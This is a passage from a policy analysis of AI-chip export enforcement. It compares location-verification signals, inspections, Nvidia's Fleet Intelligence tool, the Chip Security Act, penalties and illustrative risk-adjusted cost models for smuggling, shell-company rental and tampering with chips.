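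Opening chips may also be expensive for honest owners. If opening a $30,000 chip ruins it, 30 inspections cost $900,000 and 229 cost nearly $7 million. Imaging a board from outside avoids that loss but reveals less about changes inside the silicon. A cheaper procedure might scan several hundred chips and open only those that look unusual.

### Signals compared with visits

In September 2026, researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) found timed signals more cost-effective than physical inspections. They concluded that the best system would probably combine the signals with a small number of inspections. The earlier estimates are consistent with this finding, at under $1 million over several years for a software-only location check and about $11 million a year for CNAS's random inspections.

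These comparisons concern where chips are. Timed signals reveal almost nothing about tampering at a declared address, so spending on a signal network does not buy any of the protection in the table above. A few inspections do more than confirm the signals, because inspectors could also check seals and open some chips.

Avellar suggests using timed signals as a first line of detection, then following up anomalies with video or on-site inspections. She describes on-site visits as effective but too labour-intensive for routine use by BIS, which has a small budget and outdated technology. Video inspections cost less, but an owner could stage them or use AI to generate a false feed. Following up anomalies works well against smuggling, but altered chips that keep reporting normally would never trigger a visit, so some inspections would have to stay random.

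### Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool already does part of this by verifying which chips a customer has and where they are. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require some foreign AI-focused cloud providers (neoclouds) to use it. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports Nvidia's figure of more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs covered. Nvidia also said it would check customers' sites after delivery.

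The tool began as an optional service. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* described software that customers could install to monitor their chips, and that used response times from Nvidia's servers to estimate their location. Nvidia made it generally available in May 2026, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). An open-source program on the customer's servers collects operating data without changing anything on the chips and sends it to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. The tool supports the Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, and the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. For the two newer generations, it also uses attestation to confirm that the components are genuine and their configuration is intact.

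That last function could reveal some tampering, particularly altered firmware. It is missing on Hopper chips, including those in the Hao Global case. Their operating data comes from a program running on a server the owner controls, so it is less reliable if the owner wants to deceive Nvidia.

The coverage is also modest. The 100,000 GPUs are fewer than the 140,000 chips that CNAS researchers estimated smugglers had moved in 2024, and many belong to customers who adopted the tool while it was voluntary and presumably had little to hide. Nvidia has not given a start date for the new requirement or explained exactly how it will verify locations. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the company has disclosed no penalties or enforcement procedures. A neocloud that depends on Nvidia for its next order still has a reason to comply.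 *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) quotes the company's aim as combating "possible smuggling and diversion", which doesn't include tampering in place.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon make such checks compulsory. Members introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in March 2026 (Asianet Newsable, *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*). In June, Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) proposed adding a version to the annual defence bill. Eastland reported for Bloomberg in early December that the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee had given the last approval needed to include the Act in the final defence package. The Act had not become law by then, but it is likely to, because Congress has passed a defence bill every year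 for more than half a century.

Huizenga's version would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered data-centre chips sent abroad. The mechanism could be a timed signal, a periodic audit at the customer's site or a regular declaration by a trusted company that all its chips are accounted for. Commerce could also keep a record of where each chip is and who uses it, much like the registry CNAS proposed. The duty applies when somebody exports a chip, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country, so it doesn't seem to cover chips already abroad until they are re-exported or transferred. The final text may differ, although Eastland's sources described the changes as minimal.

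Under the Act, the final rule may require companies to tell BIS when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has stayed out of forbidden countries, including when there is evidence of actual or attempted tampering. Companies would first get reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism, since a fault can look like an attack. Within two years of enactment, Commerce would have to estimate the break cost, meaning what it would cost to tamper with chips at scale. It would repeat the assessment annually for three more years and could require stronger mechanisms, setting a deadline of up to two years after an assessment. If the Act became law at the end of 2026, the first stronger mechanisms might not be compulsory until the end of 2030.

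The text also bars Commerce from reading the Act as an instruction to require a kill switch or a location check that needs physical changes to the hardware. Most of the resulting checks would therefore run in software or firmware, where a successful bypass is easiest to copy.

### The objections to tracking

The chip industry has opposed the Act as unworkable. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the requirements new, untested and potentially unfeasible, according to Infobae. In a letter of July 2025, industry called the tracking requirement "burdensome", according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. In *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, Hoefer (2025) argues that tracking would not work at scale and would create a target for hackers. He also expects honest companies to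 bear the cost while organised smugglers evade tracking, for example by sending signals through intermediate servers.

Intermediate servers can mislead systems that infer location from an internet address. They are much less effective against timing checks, because the challenge still has to reach the chip that holds the key, and the detour slows the reply. A server near the landmark can shorten the delay only if it can sign the reply itself, so the key is again the weak point.

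Events have also undercut the claim that tracking is unfeasible. Bill Foster, an Illinois congressman who co-sponsors the Act, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had said in private that the company could comply, though they never put it in writing. Infobae reports that Nvidia did not confirm his account. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require some foreign customers to use its location tool. It is still fair to call the tool "untested" in one respect, because Nvidia has published no results on how it performs against an owner trying to defeat it. The Foundation for American Innovation, which supports the Act, concedes that software checks are easier to fool than checks designed into the hardware. It argues that they still deter large projects, where a smuggler would have to fake the location of thousands of chips at once.

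Security worries are harder to dismiss. China's cybersecurity regulator has questioned Nvidia about whether location features could let the United States into its customers' systems, and Nvidia denies that they could. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which argues for the bill, notes that the bill's text cannot be read to require kill switches. A timed signal needs little more than a signed reply, so it reveals much less about a customer than a program that regularly sends operating data to the chipmaker. Any new software on a chip can still contain flaws, and under Huizenga's version Commerce would study whether the stronger mechanisms would introduce them.

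The Act would let officials locate a chip but not turn it off, so an owner who keeps chips at the approved address would have no reason to defeat the mechanism. Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require every advanced processor to verify a licence before it could operate. A smuggled chip would then not work until somebody broke the licence check. A lawful owner whose licence had expired or covered too little computing would also have a reason to break the check, even without moving the chip.

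## From discovery to attribution and punishment

An official who learns that a chip has a broken seal or a bypassed licence still has to find out who is responsible, prove it, and impose a penalty that affects them. In the risk-adjusted cost, R = M + p(L + aS), these steps determine a and S. Suppose investigators identify the culprit in 60% of discovered cases, can prove the offence in half of those, and can reach the culprit or their assets in 40% of the proven ones. Only 12% of discoveries then end in punishment. A nominal penalty of $500,000 per chip therefore adds $60,000 to the expected cost of being discovered, and only $6,000 to R if the chance of discovery is 10%.

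Each route also involves several parties with different risks. A Chinese company that buys smuggled chips has its own a and S. Its broker's prison term affects the company only through the price the broker charges.

### Who investigators find first

In a smuggling case, the purchase order, customs declaration and freight booking carry the name of a broker or front company, so American prosecutors have mainly charged sellers, brokers and people who ran front companies. Investigators usually need someone in the chain to talk before they can reach the buyer. The Super Micro broker's plea agreement requires him to give information, but he may know only the next intermediary. If investigators have a 50% chance of getting from each link to the next, they would get through three links to the buyer about 12% of the time.

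In a rental, the provider has a known address, signs the contract and, under the November 2026 rule, has to answer for large rentals to restricted customers. It can help its own case by handing over the customer's file. If the file identifies only a Singapore resident who holds shares for somebody else, investigators still don't know which company is behind the rental. Payment records may lead them further if the banks cooperate.

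Tampering gives investigators the best starting point, since the records correctly name the owner and the altered chip is on the owner's premises. The owner can still claim that a thief swapped the chip, a tenant had access to the server, or a technician sold computing time on the side. Any of these could be true, and an honest owner would give the same explanation.

The scale of the tampering helps show whether managers knew about it. One technician might alter ten chips in a single rack unnoticed, but altering 2,000 by hand would take staff, equipment and downtime that managers would notice. Scale is weaker evidence for a software bypass, because one person with an administrator's password could install it on 2,000 chips in an evening. Investigators would then look at who used the extra computing power.

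| Route | Found first | May stay hidden | Hardest thing to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggling | Broker or front company | Buyer of the chips | That the buyer knew how the chips arrived |
| Shell-company rental | Cloud provider | Company behind the front | Who controls the front |
| Tampering in place | Registered owner | Tenant, insider or thief, if the owner is innocent | Who altered the chip |

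A regulator could avoid the argument over tampering by making the owner responsible for the chip's condition, whoever altered it. For fines, this would bring *a* close to 1, but an owner whose chip a hacker had altered would be fined too. The change would require a new rule or a condition in the export licence. Without one, an owner who disables a feature on a lawfully held chip may not have broken American export law, and S could be zero.

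### Which penalties reach a buyer in China

The U.S. Code's *Penalties* section for the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 applies to buyers as well as exporters. It prohibits anyone from buying, storing, using or financing controlled goods while knowing of a violation connected with them. A company in Shenzhen that knowingly runs smuggled H100s can therefore violate U.S. law even if it operates only in China.

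For wilful violations, courts can imprison an individual for up to 20 years and fine a person or company up to $1 million. Anyone convicted also forfeits the goods, the proceeds and any property used in the offence. The Commerce Department can impose civil fines without proving wilfulness, up to twice the value of the transaction or a fixed sum per violation, whichever is greater. The eCFR's *Adjustments for inflation to civil monetary penalties* lists the fixed sum as $374,474. That figure still applies because the government skipped the 2026 adjustment, according to Baker McKenzie's *US Inflation Adjustment for Federal Civil Monetary Penalties Nixed for 2026*.

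For an order like Earthmade's 27 servers at about $7.6 million, the civil limit would be about $15.2 million, or $70,000 per chip if each server held eight chips. The maximum criminal fine for a single violation would be only about $4,600 per chip. Because the civil limit grows with the transaction, it does not shrink per chip as a scheme gets larger, as a fixed penalty does. A House bill would double the civil limit to four times the value of the transaction, according to FDD Action's *Action Alert* (2026), which supports the bill.

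These are maximums, and collecting them depends on where the offender and their money are:

| Penalty | Broker in the United States | Buyer in China |
|---|---|---|
| Prison, up to 20 years | Yes, after conviction | Only if they travel to a country that will hand them over |
| Fines and forfeiture | Up to what they own | Only assets that American or cooperating authorities can seize |
| Loss of export privileges | Ends their lawful export business | Matters if they also re-export American goods |
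| Entity List | Covers foreign parties only | Yes, through their suppliers |

After a conviction, Commerce can deny export privileges for up to ten years and extend the ban to people and firms connected with the offender. The ban might put a legitimate distributor out of business, but a front company can close and reopen under another name.

The Entity List is the penalty most likely to hurt a Chinese buyer because it needs no arrest or trial. Suppliers must obtain a licence before selling American goods to a listed company. A company already barred from buying advanced chips loses access to other American technology, which hurts a large manufacturer much more than a company that only runs a data centre. Kelley Drye's *BIS Extends Suspension Of The Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) notes that companies have evaded the list by trading through affiliates.

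Listing can also come late. Megaspeed was added to the Entity List on 23 November 2026, about 17 months after Nvidia had stopped selling to it. RedState's *New Revelations About Lutnick's Security Detail Put Commerce's Priorities Under Scrutiny* (2026) cites a trade expert who told The Atlantic that the listing's wording could still leave the company with access to many types of AI chips.

### From an alarm to proof

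A monitoring system can give investigators a long list of suspects, most of them innocent. Suppose it tests 100,000 chips, of which 100 have been altered. The alarm goes off for 90% of the altered chips and, by mistake, for 1% of the others:

real alarms = 0.90 × 100 = 90

false alarms = 0.01 × 99,900 = 999

share of alarms that are real = 90 / (90 + 999) ≈ 8%

Unaltered chips outnumber altered ones by 999 to one, so even a small error rate produces many more false alarms than real ones. BIS made 1,840 checks in fiscal year 2025 across every kind of controlled export, according to Mondaq's *BIS FY2025 Annual Report Signals Major Increase In Export Enforcement*. Visiting all 1,089 chips would take about 60% as many. If the system ran weekly and its mistakes fell on different chips each time, it would raise about 52,000 false alarms a year.

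A second, independent test with the same accuracy would leave 81 altered and about 10 unaltered chips flagged, so 89% of the remaining alarms would be real. But requiring a chip to fail both tests would miss 19 of the 100 altered chips. It is also hard to make the tests independent. If a congested line caused the first false alarm, repeating the timing test an hour later may produce another. A seal inspection would be a better second test because congestion doesn't affect it.

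Grouping the alarms by site can help even more. A site with 1,000 unaltered chips would produce about ten alarms. If all 100 altered chips were at one site of that size, it would produce about 99. Chance could hardly explain that many, but a faulty firmware update could, so investigators would check for one first. If those 100 chips were spread over 100 sites of that size, each site would produce about 11 alarms instead of ten, and none would stand out.

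### Is one detection enough?

In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a way for rival states to verify each other's use of AI chips. The paper applies the covert-adversary model. An openly hostile state can attack the monitoring as often as it likes, but a state that wants its cheating to stay secret loses as soon as one attempt is discovered. The defender can therefore layer several imperfect checks and sample at random, since catching a single instance is enough.

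With the invented figures above, inspectors who followed up 54 of the 1,089 alarms, chosen at random, would have about a 99% chance of visiting at least one altered chip.

Cankaya also raises the main objection. A record that fails to match could come from cheating, from a cosmic ray flipping a bit, or from checking software that handled an unusual case badly. A cheat who expects the other side to dismiss anomalies as malfunctions has less to fear from detection, but the agreement will soon collapse if every malfunction is treated as cheating. He cites the mistaken assessment of Iraq's weapons of mass destruction to show the danger of acting on ambiguous technical signs.

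He replies that the parties should test the system beforehand to learn which false alarms it typically produces. They should also agree on a procedure that discloses more at each step until they can attribute an anomaly to either technical error or malice. In the chip example, the steps might be repeating the test, checking the server's maintenance records, inspecting the seal, and finally opening the chip. Refusing a step would not prove that the owner had cheated, but the agreement could penalize the refusal.

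Such a procedure would make the single-detection argument much stronger, but nobody has designed one that rival states accept, and Cankaya asks his readers for suggestions. It also would not show who altered a chip, so an owner could still blame an insider for the one that inspectors found. Cankaya notes that attackers can practise in secret on copies of the monitoring equipment. A state that did so would make its early mistakes without being detected, although it would still have to get past every layer of the real system on each attempt.

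### Investigators and delay

BIS has fewer than 200 special agents, according to RedState's account of The Atlantic's reporting. The Atlantic also reported that Commerce had moved some of them to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's security detail, usually three or four at a time. Commerce acknowledged temporary assignments and cited threats against Lutnick. It said it had increased the number of BIS agents but gave no figures. Nobody has shown that the assignments delayed a chip case. The departure of experienced employees may be a larger loss. Former officials estimated to CBS News that up to 50 had left over 18 months.

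Congress gave the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) $235 million for fiscal year 2026, and the administration has asked for $450 million for 2027, according to Torres Trade Law. BIS had asked for $303 million for 2026, according to its *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025). Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides* reports that the 2027 request would pay for 290 more agents and raise the number of export control officers abroad from 25 to over 65. The new agents would more than double the present force, if Congress approves the money and BIS can recruit them. GAO, Congress's auditor, found that BIS had no long-term plan for the staff it needs.

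Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July 2026 that investigators had more cases and leads than they could handle, according to Mondaq's *Export Controls Are Entering A New Era*. In the same testimony, he called the penalties imposed before the present administration "anemic" (Kessler 2026, *FY27 BIS Budget*). Penalties rose from about $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, but indictments and arrests rose only from 112 to 162. One $95 million fine, on the design-software company Cadence, made up most of the $108 million in administrative penalties for 2025. The typical penalty and the chance of receiving one have therefore probably risen much less than the total. These figures also cover every kind of controlled export, so they are a poor guide to the risk a chip smuggler faces.

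Cases also take years. The Super Micro broker is due to be sentenced about 28 months after the spring 2025 shipments, and prosecutors indicted Earthmade's owner in September 2026 over sales that began in 2023. Someone who discounts the future by 30% a year would see a $1 million penalty three years away as equivalent to one of about $455,000 today. Delay also lets a scheme continue, and other smugglers cannot learn from a case that is still secret.

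Authorities have five years from an offence to bring civil or criminal action under the Export Control Reform Act, and a House bill would extend this to ten, according to FDD Action. The extension could matter most for tampering, because an alteration made in a chip's first year might be discovered only when someone dismantles the server six years later, after the current limit has passed.

### Paying people to report

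An insider can raise both *p* and *a*, because they know who gave the orders and may have the messages to prove it. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would pay informants 10–30% of the fines collected as a result of their original information, according to the Office of Senator Mike Rounds' *Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China*. The House version would apply to enforcement actions worth more than $1 million, according to FDD Action. BIS would have to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible report and update the informant every 30 days. The bill would also protect informants' identities and prohibit retaliation.

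The Senate passed the bill by unanimous consent on 20 May 2026 and sent it to the House, where it was "held at the desk", according to wtfvote.us' *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved a similar House bill by 43 votes to 1 in April.

If BIS collected the maximum civil fine on a $7.6 million order, an informant would receive between about $1.5 million and $4.6 million. But the bill pays a share of what BIS collects, so an informant who exposed a shell company with no assets would receive almost nothing. So would an employee of a Chinese buyer, or a technician in Malaysia whose employer had altered its chips without breaking an American rule. The reward is therefore largest for insiders at solvent companies within reach of American courts, where *a* and S are already highest. A fixed payment for information that led to the recovery of chips would extend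 the incentive to the other routes.

The 60-day deadline could also strain BIS. The bill provides no new appropriations and pays for the programme from fines. More reports would help only if the bureau had enough investigators to sort the useful ones from the rest.

### Certainty or severity

Congress is considering longer time limits, larger fines and rewards for informants, while the administration wants more agents. Nagin (2013) reviewed the evidence on deterrence in *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* and concluded that the certainty of being caught deters crime more effectively than the severity of the punishment. He found little sign that lengthening already long sentences deters enough crime to justify the cost. This agrees with the older felony studies that Becker cited. For chip smuggling, it suggests that raising the 20-year maximum would achieve less than doubling the number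 of investigators.

The evidence on the speed of punishment is less clear. Hawaii's HOPE programme gave people on probation short jail stays soon after every violation, and an early trial found far less drug use and fewer new arrests. A later trial in four other states found little improvement over ordinary probation. Prompt punishment may work only under particular conditions, and it would be harder to deliver for export violations, because investigating forged papers takes much longer than a drug test.

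These studies mostly concern street crime and probation. Chip brokers plan for months, keep accounts and can hire lawyers, so they might respond more to the chance and size of a penalty. The messages in the Super Micro indictment suggest otherwise, since the alleged conspirators read about other arrests and continued. One case can't settle the question, but it fits Nagin's emphasis on what people expect to happen to them.

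Potential offenders also have to know the rules and the penalties. CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026) reports that fines are rising while government training and outreach have slowed. Smugglers know the rules, but a small cloud provider may not know what the remote-access rule requires.

### When the attacker is a state

For a state, S is the diplomatic and trade response of other governments, which may also lose something by punishing it. Suppose a state tampers with 1,000 licensed chips worth $30 million, and punishing it would provoke trade retaliation that costs the other governments $1 billion. Those governments have a strong reason to accept an implausible story about a rogue technician. A state that expects this can cheat in amounts too small to be worth a dispute, however good the inspections are.

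Export controls have already become part of such bargaining. The United States suspended its rule on listed companies' affiliates in exchange for China suspending limits on rare-earth exports, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026). In November 2026 BIS extended its suspension by two months. It gave no substantive reason, but Crowell & Moring notes that the new end date matches the end of the extended trade truce. China's commerce ministry extended its own suspension of export controls on 16 American entities for two months from 10 November, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026).

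The two suspensions show that each government will set aside a control when the other offers something it wants. Neither was a response to smuggling or tampering, but a state deciding whether to cheat could reasonably expect punishments to be set aside in the same way. In WXXI News' *The White House's preferred economic tools are hitting snags* (2026), former BIS official Kate Koren says that switching between promoting sales to China and protecting technology has confused the agency itself.

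FDD Action argues that Congress should write controls into law so that China cannot treat each summit as a chance to undo them. A sanction written into law would be harder to trade away, so anyone considering cheating would have more reason to expect it. It would also be harder to lift once the cheating stopped, which would give a state already caught less reason to stop.

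## The three routes compared with and without risk

The table compares the routes on the factors that affect risk-adjusted cost. Entries marked "Cases" are based on prosecutions or seizures, although many of the charges are still allegations. Entries marked "Reasoning" are inferred from rules, technical studies or how the route works.

| Route | Who can see it | When discovery is likely | What the attacker loses | How sure attribution is | How risk grows with more chips |
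|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggling | Sellers, banks, customs, carriers, insiders (cases) | In transit, or long after delivery (cases) | The chips if officers stop them in transit, little afterwards (cases) | Broker often, buyer seldom (cases) | With each shipment, faster if shipments share people or papers (reasoning) |
| Shell-company rental | The cloud provider, its bank and its chip supplier (reasoning) | At sign-up, or when the provider orders more chips (reasoning) | Prepaid rent and some time (reasoning) | Provider at once, hidden customer seldom (reasoning) | Sharply above 12 million TPP, about 758 H100s (reasoning) |
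| Tampering in place | Staff, repair technicians, inspectors who test or open chips (reasoning) | At an inspection, a repair or a leak, or never (reasoning) | The chips and the work put into them (reasoning) | Owner almost certain, the person who did it less so (reasoning) | Steadily for work by hand, hardly at all for a software bypass (reasoning) |

Only four of the fifteen entries are based on cases, and all four concern smuggling. Any ranking of the routes by risk therefore compares smuggling, which investigators have partly observed, with shell-company rental and chip tampering, which they have hardly observed.

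### A worked example per chip

Suppose an attacker wants to use one H100 for three years. Every input below is illustrative. Money is in thousands of dollars, the chip's lawful price is 30, and b is the break cost. The rental runs around the clock for 26,280 hours at $2 an hour.

| Route | M | p | L | a | S | R = M + p(L + aS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggling | 45 | 0.3 | 45 | 0.2 | 50 | 61.5 |
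| Shell-company rental | 52.6 | 0.3 | 5 | 0.3 | 50 | 58.6 |
| Tampering in place | 30 + b | 0.05 | 30 + b | 0.9 | 50 | 33.75 + 1.05b |

Before counting the risk of discovery, smuggling is cheaper than rental by 7.6. That risk adds 16.5 to the cost of smuggling but only 6 to the cost of rental, because a smuggler can lose the whole chip, while a renter loses a few months' rent. With risk counted, rental is cheaper by 2.9. The benchmark for the chip's protection therefore rises from 45, the cost of smuggling without risk, to 58.6, the cost of rental with risk.

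The margin of 2.9 is small enough that fairly modest changes to the inputs reverse it. Smuggling becomes the cheaper route again if its chance of discovery is below about 25%. The earlier rough estimates put the value of charged cases at 14% to 19% of the flow, and officers stopped a far smaller share.

R for smuggling also depends on who bears the loss of a seized shipment. In the example, the buyer finances the scheme and loses the money if customs officers find the chips. If the buyer pays on delivery instead, L is close to zero, because the black-market price already covers the broker's losses, and R falls to 48.

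Unlike a rental, a smuggled chip also leaves the buyer with something to resell after three years. If it could be resold for more than about $4,200, a low price for a $30,000 chip, smuggling would again be cheaper. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, found rents for every GPU model it tracked 9% to 143% above what steady depreciation over six years would imply, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. Electricity favors renting, since rent includes it. At an assumed 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, powering and cooling an H100 for three years costs about $2,800.

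The length of use matters most. Before counting risk, $45,000 buys about two years and seven months of rental at $2 an hour. Renting chips for a single three-month training run would cost about $4,400 per chip, so rental is clearly the better choice for that use, with or without risk.

### The same sums at market prices

A rent of $2 an hour for an H100 is out of date. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October 2026 an index of actual transactions was at $2.74 an hour and the median advertised rate was $3.53. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* gives a range of $2.10 to $2.70 for contract rentals in April. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said in November that customers renewing multiyear rentals of Hopper chips such as the H100 were paying up to twice their original rate (Observer's *Even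 Nvidia's Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang's Rubin Chips* (2026)).

At $2.74 an hour, three years of rental costs $72,000, or $78,700 with risk included, if L is set at a tenth of the rent, roughly as before. Smuggling, at $45,000, is then the cheapest alternative to tampering with or without risk. If a smuggled H100 cost between about $58,000 and $72,000, smuggling would still be cheaper than rental before counting risk but more expensive after.

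The smuggling price has moved even further for the newer B300. The Standard's *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China*, a Reuters report from April 2026, put the price of an eight-chip server in late 2025 at about 4 million yuan in China and $500,000 in the United States. By April the server cost about 7 million yuan, or $1 million, in China and $550,000 in the United States. *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that by late November sellers in Shenzhen were asking up to $3.4 million, five to six times the American price.

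Rents rose more slowly. A B300 rented for $4.55 an hour in November 2025, $7.72 at the end of October 2026 and $7.19 a few weeks later, according to The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand*.

The next table repeats the example with these prices, again in thousands of dollars per chip. The sanction and the chances of discovery and attribution keep their illustrative values. L is zero for the smuggled B300s because a server on sale in Shenzhen has already completed the journey. The 2026 column uses an asking price of $3 million per server, and the cost of tampering is based on the April price in the United States.

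| | H100, October 2026 rent | B300, late 2025 | B300, late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggling, money alone | 45 (assumed) | 71.4 | 375 |
| Smuggling, with risk | 61.5 | 74.4 | 378 |
| Rental, money alone | 72.0 | 119.6 | 189.0 |
| Rental, with risk | 78.7 | 127.7 | 199.1 |
| Tampering, with risk | 33.75 + 1.05b | 67.9 + 1.05b | 74.4 + 1.05b |

Within a year, a smuggled B300 went from costing about 60% as much as three years' rent to about twice as much. Counting risk doesn't change the order of the routes in any of the three columns, because their money costs are too far apart. Risk does change the order in the round-number example, but this happens only when smuggling and renting cost nearly the same. Market prices have recently moved the benchmark much more than risk has.

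Industry sources quoted by The Standard linked the sharp rise in prices in the spring to the crackdown on smuggling and the March prosecution of the Super Micro co-founder, as well as to strong demand and uncertainty over H200 exports. Some of the deterrent effect of prosecutions therefore reaches buyers through M rather than through p or S.

The 2026 smuggling price is the weakest number in the table because it is an asking price. A reseller in Shenzhen said that B300 servers had long been out of stock and that buyers were having to settle for H200s, H100s or even A100s, according to *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元* (方, 2026), a Taiwanese report that draws on the South China Morning Post. If few servers sell at $3 million, the true cost of smuggling one is unknown. The rental figure is probably too low for a front company, because published rents are what ordinary customers pay. But a front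 company could pay about $14 an hour, nearly double the market rent, before a smuggled chip at $375,000 became cheaper on money alone.

Somebody already in China can also rent chips there. In October 2026, H100s in the Yangtze River Delta rented for 14.32 yuan (about $2.05) an hour including tax, according to the Shanghai Metals Market's *H200 near-spot leased at 127,000, H100 five-year closed listing at 82,000*. Over three years that comes to about $53,800, well below the $72,000 for renting abroad at the October transaction price. The customer needs no front company, and the owner has already taken the risk of importing the chips, many of which were presumably smuggled. Supply is limited, however, and one dealer's 384 H200 servers were gone in about a week.

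This local market may be the benchmark for someone content with H100s, but it may be of no use to someone who needs thousands of the newest chips in one place.

### Loud smuggling and quiet tampering

Smuggling leaves more records than tampering, but the prosecutions suggest that few people read them in time. Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang allegedly shipped chips for nearly three years before the case against them, and the Janford group for more than two. Prosecutors indicted Earthmade's owner in September 2026 for shipments that ended in 2024. Hao Global is the main exception, since agents stopped one of its shipments about three months after its first export.

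These periods overstate the time to discovery, because investigators usually know about a scheme before they charge anyone. They also leave out undiscovered schemes, which has the opposite effect.

The trade as a whole is easy to notice. Ferreira describes buying restricted chips in Shenzhen as simply asking the right person, and a price service publishes H100 rental prices. Identifying the buyers is much harder, partly because they try to stay hidden. Many Chinese technology companies avoid holding Nvidia hardware on their own books for fear of American sanctions, according to sources quoted by The Standard. Their caution suggests that S is not zero for buyers in China and that they already work to keep *a* low.

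Tampering is plausibly harder to detect than the other routes, because the chips never move and the owner's records stay correct. But nobody has tested this, and the 0.05 chance of discovery in the worked example is its least supported input. If that chance were 0.3, as it is for the other routes, R would be 52.5 + 1.3b instead of 33.75 + 1.05b.

How easily tampering is detected will depend on monitoring that mostly doesn't exist yet. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes six ways of checking how a data centre uses its chips. One relies on security features in the chips, another on taps on the network between chips, and a third on sensors outside the chips that measure things like power use. An owner who had disabled a chip's usage limit would still have to explain what the taps and sensors recorded.

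The other three methods rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. The paper judges these methods closer to ready but says their effectiveness is unclear, because it depends on how many accomplices there are, how loyal they are and how well they lie. It expects the technical methods to remain possible to circumvent until researchers make much more progress.

### What location checks and the rental rule would change

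Location checks would mainly affect smuggling. The exporter or chipmaker could also detect it, and would do so at the first failed check after the chip reached China, not at a trial years later. Investigators would start from the customer who last had the chip, so they would reach the broker sooner, but not necessarily the buyer. A thousand chips that stopped responding together would also stand out more than one. But a failed check doesn't bring the chip back or switch it off, so L would change little once the chip had arrived. Chips already in China when the checks began would be unaffected.

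Of the three routes, the November 2026 rental rule would mainly affect renting. Chip suppliers would see more of a data centre's customers, investigators would have a record to start from, and the risk of detection would rise sharply above 12 million TPP.

The rule may already be affecting rents. The fall from $7.72 to $7.19 an hour came as data centres in Asia tried to sell capacity meant for Chinese customers to buyers in the United States, according to Ronit Jain, whose company compiles the index that The Business Times cites. Rents had begun to fall in October, before the rule, so the rule can't explain the whole drop. Inside China, B300 rents rose by nearly 10% from mid-November, 方 reports.

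The premium that a willing provider charges a hidden renter outside China may cancel out the savings from lower published rents. However, a provider with idle servers may ask fewer questions.

In the round-number example, if location checks double the chance of discovering smuggling to 0.6, smuggling costs 78.0, but the benchmark doesn't move because the attacker was already going to rent at 58.6. If instead the rental rule raises a hidden renter's costs by a quarter and lifts both p and *a* to 0.4, renting costs 75.7. The attacker then switches to smuggling at 61.5, which raises the benchmark by only 2.9. With both measures in force, renting is the cheaper route at 75.7, and the benchmark rises by 17.1. These inputs are illustrative too, but the pattern doesn't depend on them. When two routes cost about the same, tightening only one mostly sends attackers to the other.

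Neither measure does much about tampering in place, because the chips stay at their declared address and the rental rule applies only if the owner sells the extra computing power to restricted customers. R for tampering stays at 33.75 + 1.05b, while the cost of the cheapest alternative rises from 58.6 to 75.7.

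## Whether covert tampering calls for a higher hardening margin

Tampering stops paying when it costs an attacker as much as the cheapest other route. Call the chip's lawful price V and the risk-adjusted cost of the cheapest alternative A. An attacker who tampers pays V plus the break cost b and risks losing both, so the two routes cost the same when

V + b + p(V + b + aS) = A

Solving for the break cost gives

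b = (A − paS) / (1 + p) − V

With the round-number inputs and only money counted, the cheapest alternative is a smuggled chip, so A is $45,000, p is zero and b is $15,000. With risk counted, the cheapest alternative is a front-company rental at about $58,600, tampering has a 5% chance of discovery, and b rises to about $23,600. The hardening margin, which is the ratio of the second b to the first, is therefore about 1.6. Risk raises b by about $8,600 because it adds about $13,600 to the cost of the alternative but only about $5,000 to the cost of tampering.

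The formula also limits how large the margin can get. If tampering could never be discovered, b would be about $28,600, or 1.9 times the money-only figure. At a 15% chance of discovery, b falls back to roughly the money-only figure of $15,000, and at about 38% or higher it is zero. Inspections that raised the chance from 5% to 40% would therefore deter this attacker from tampering with even a chip that had no physical protection.

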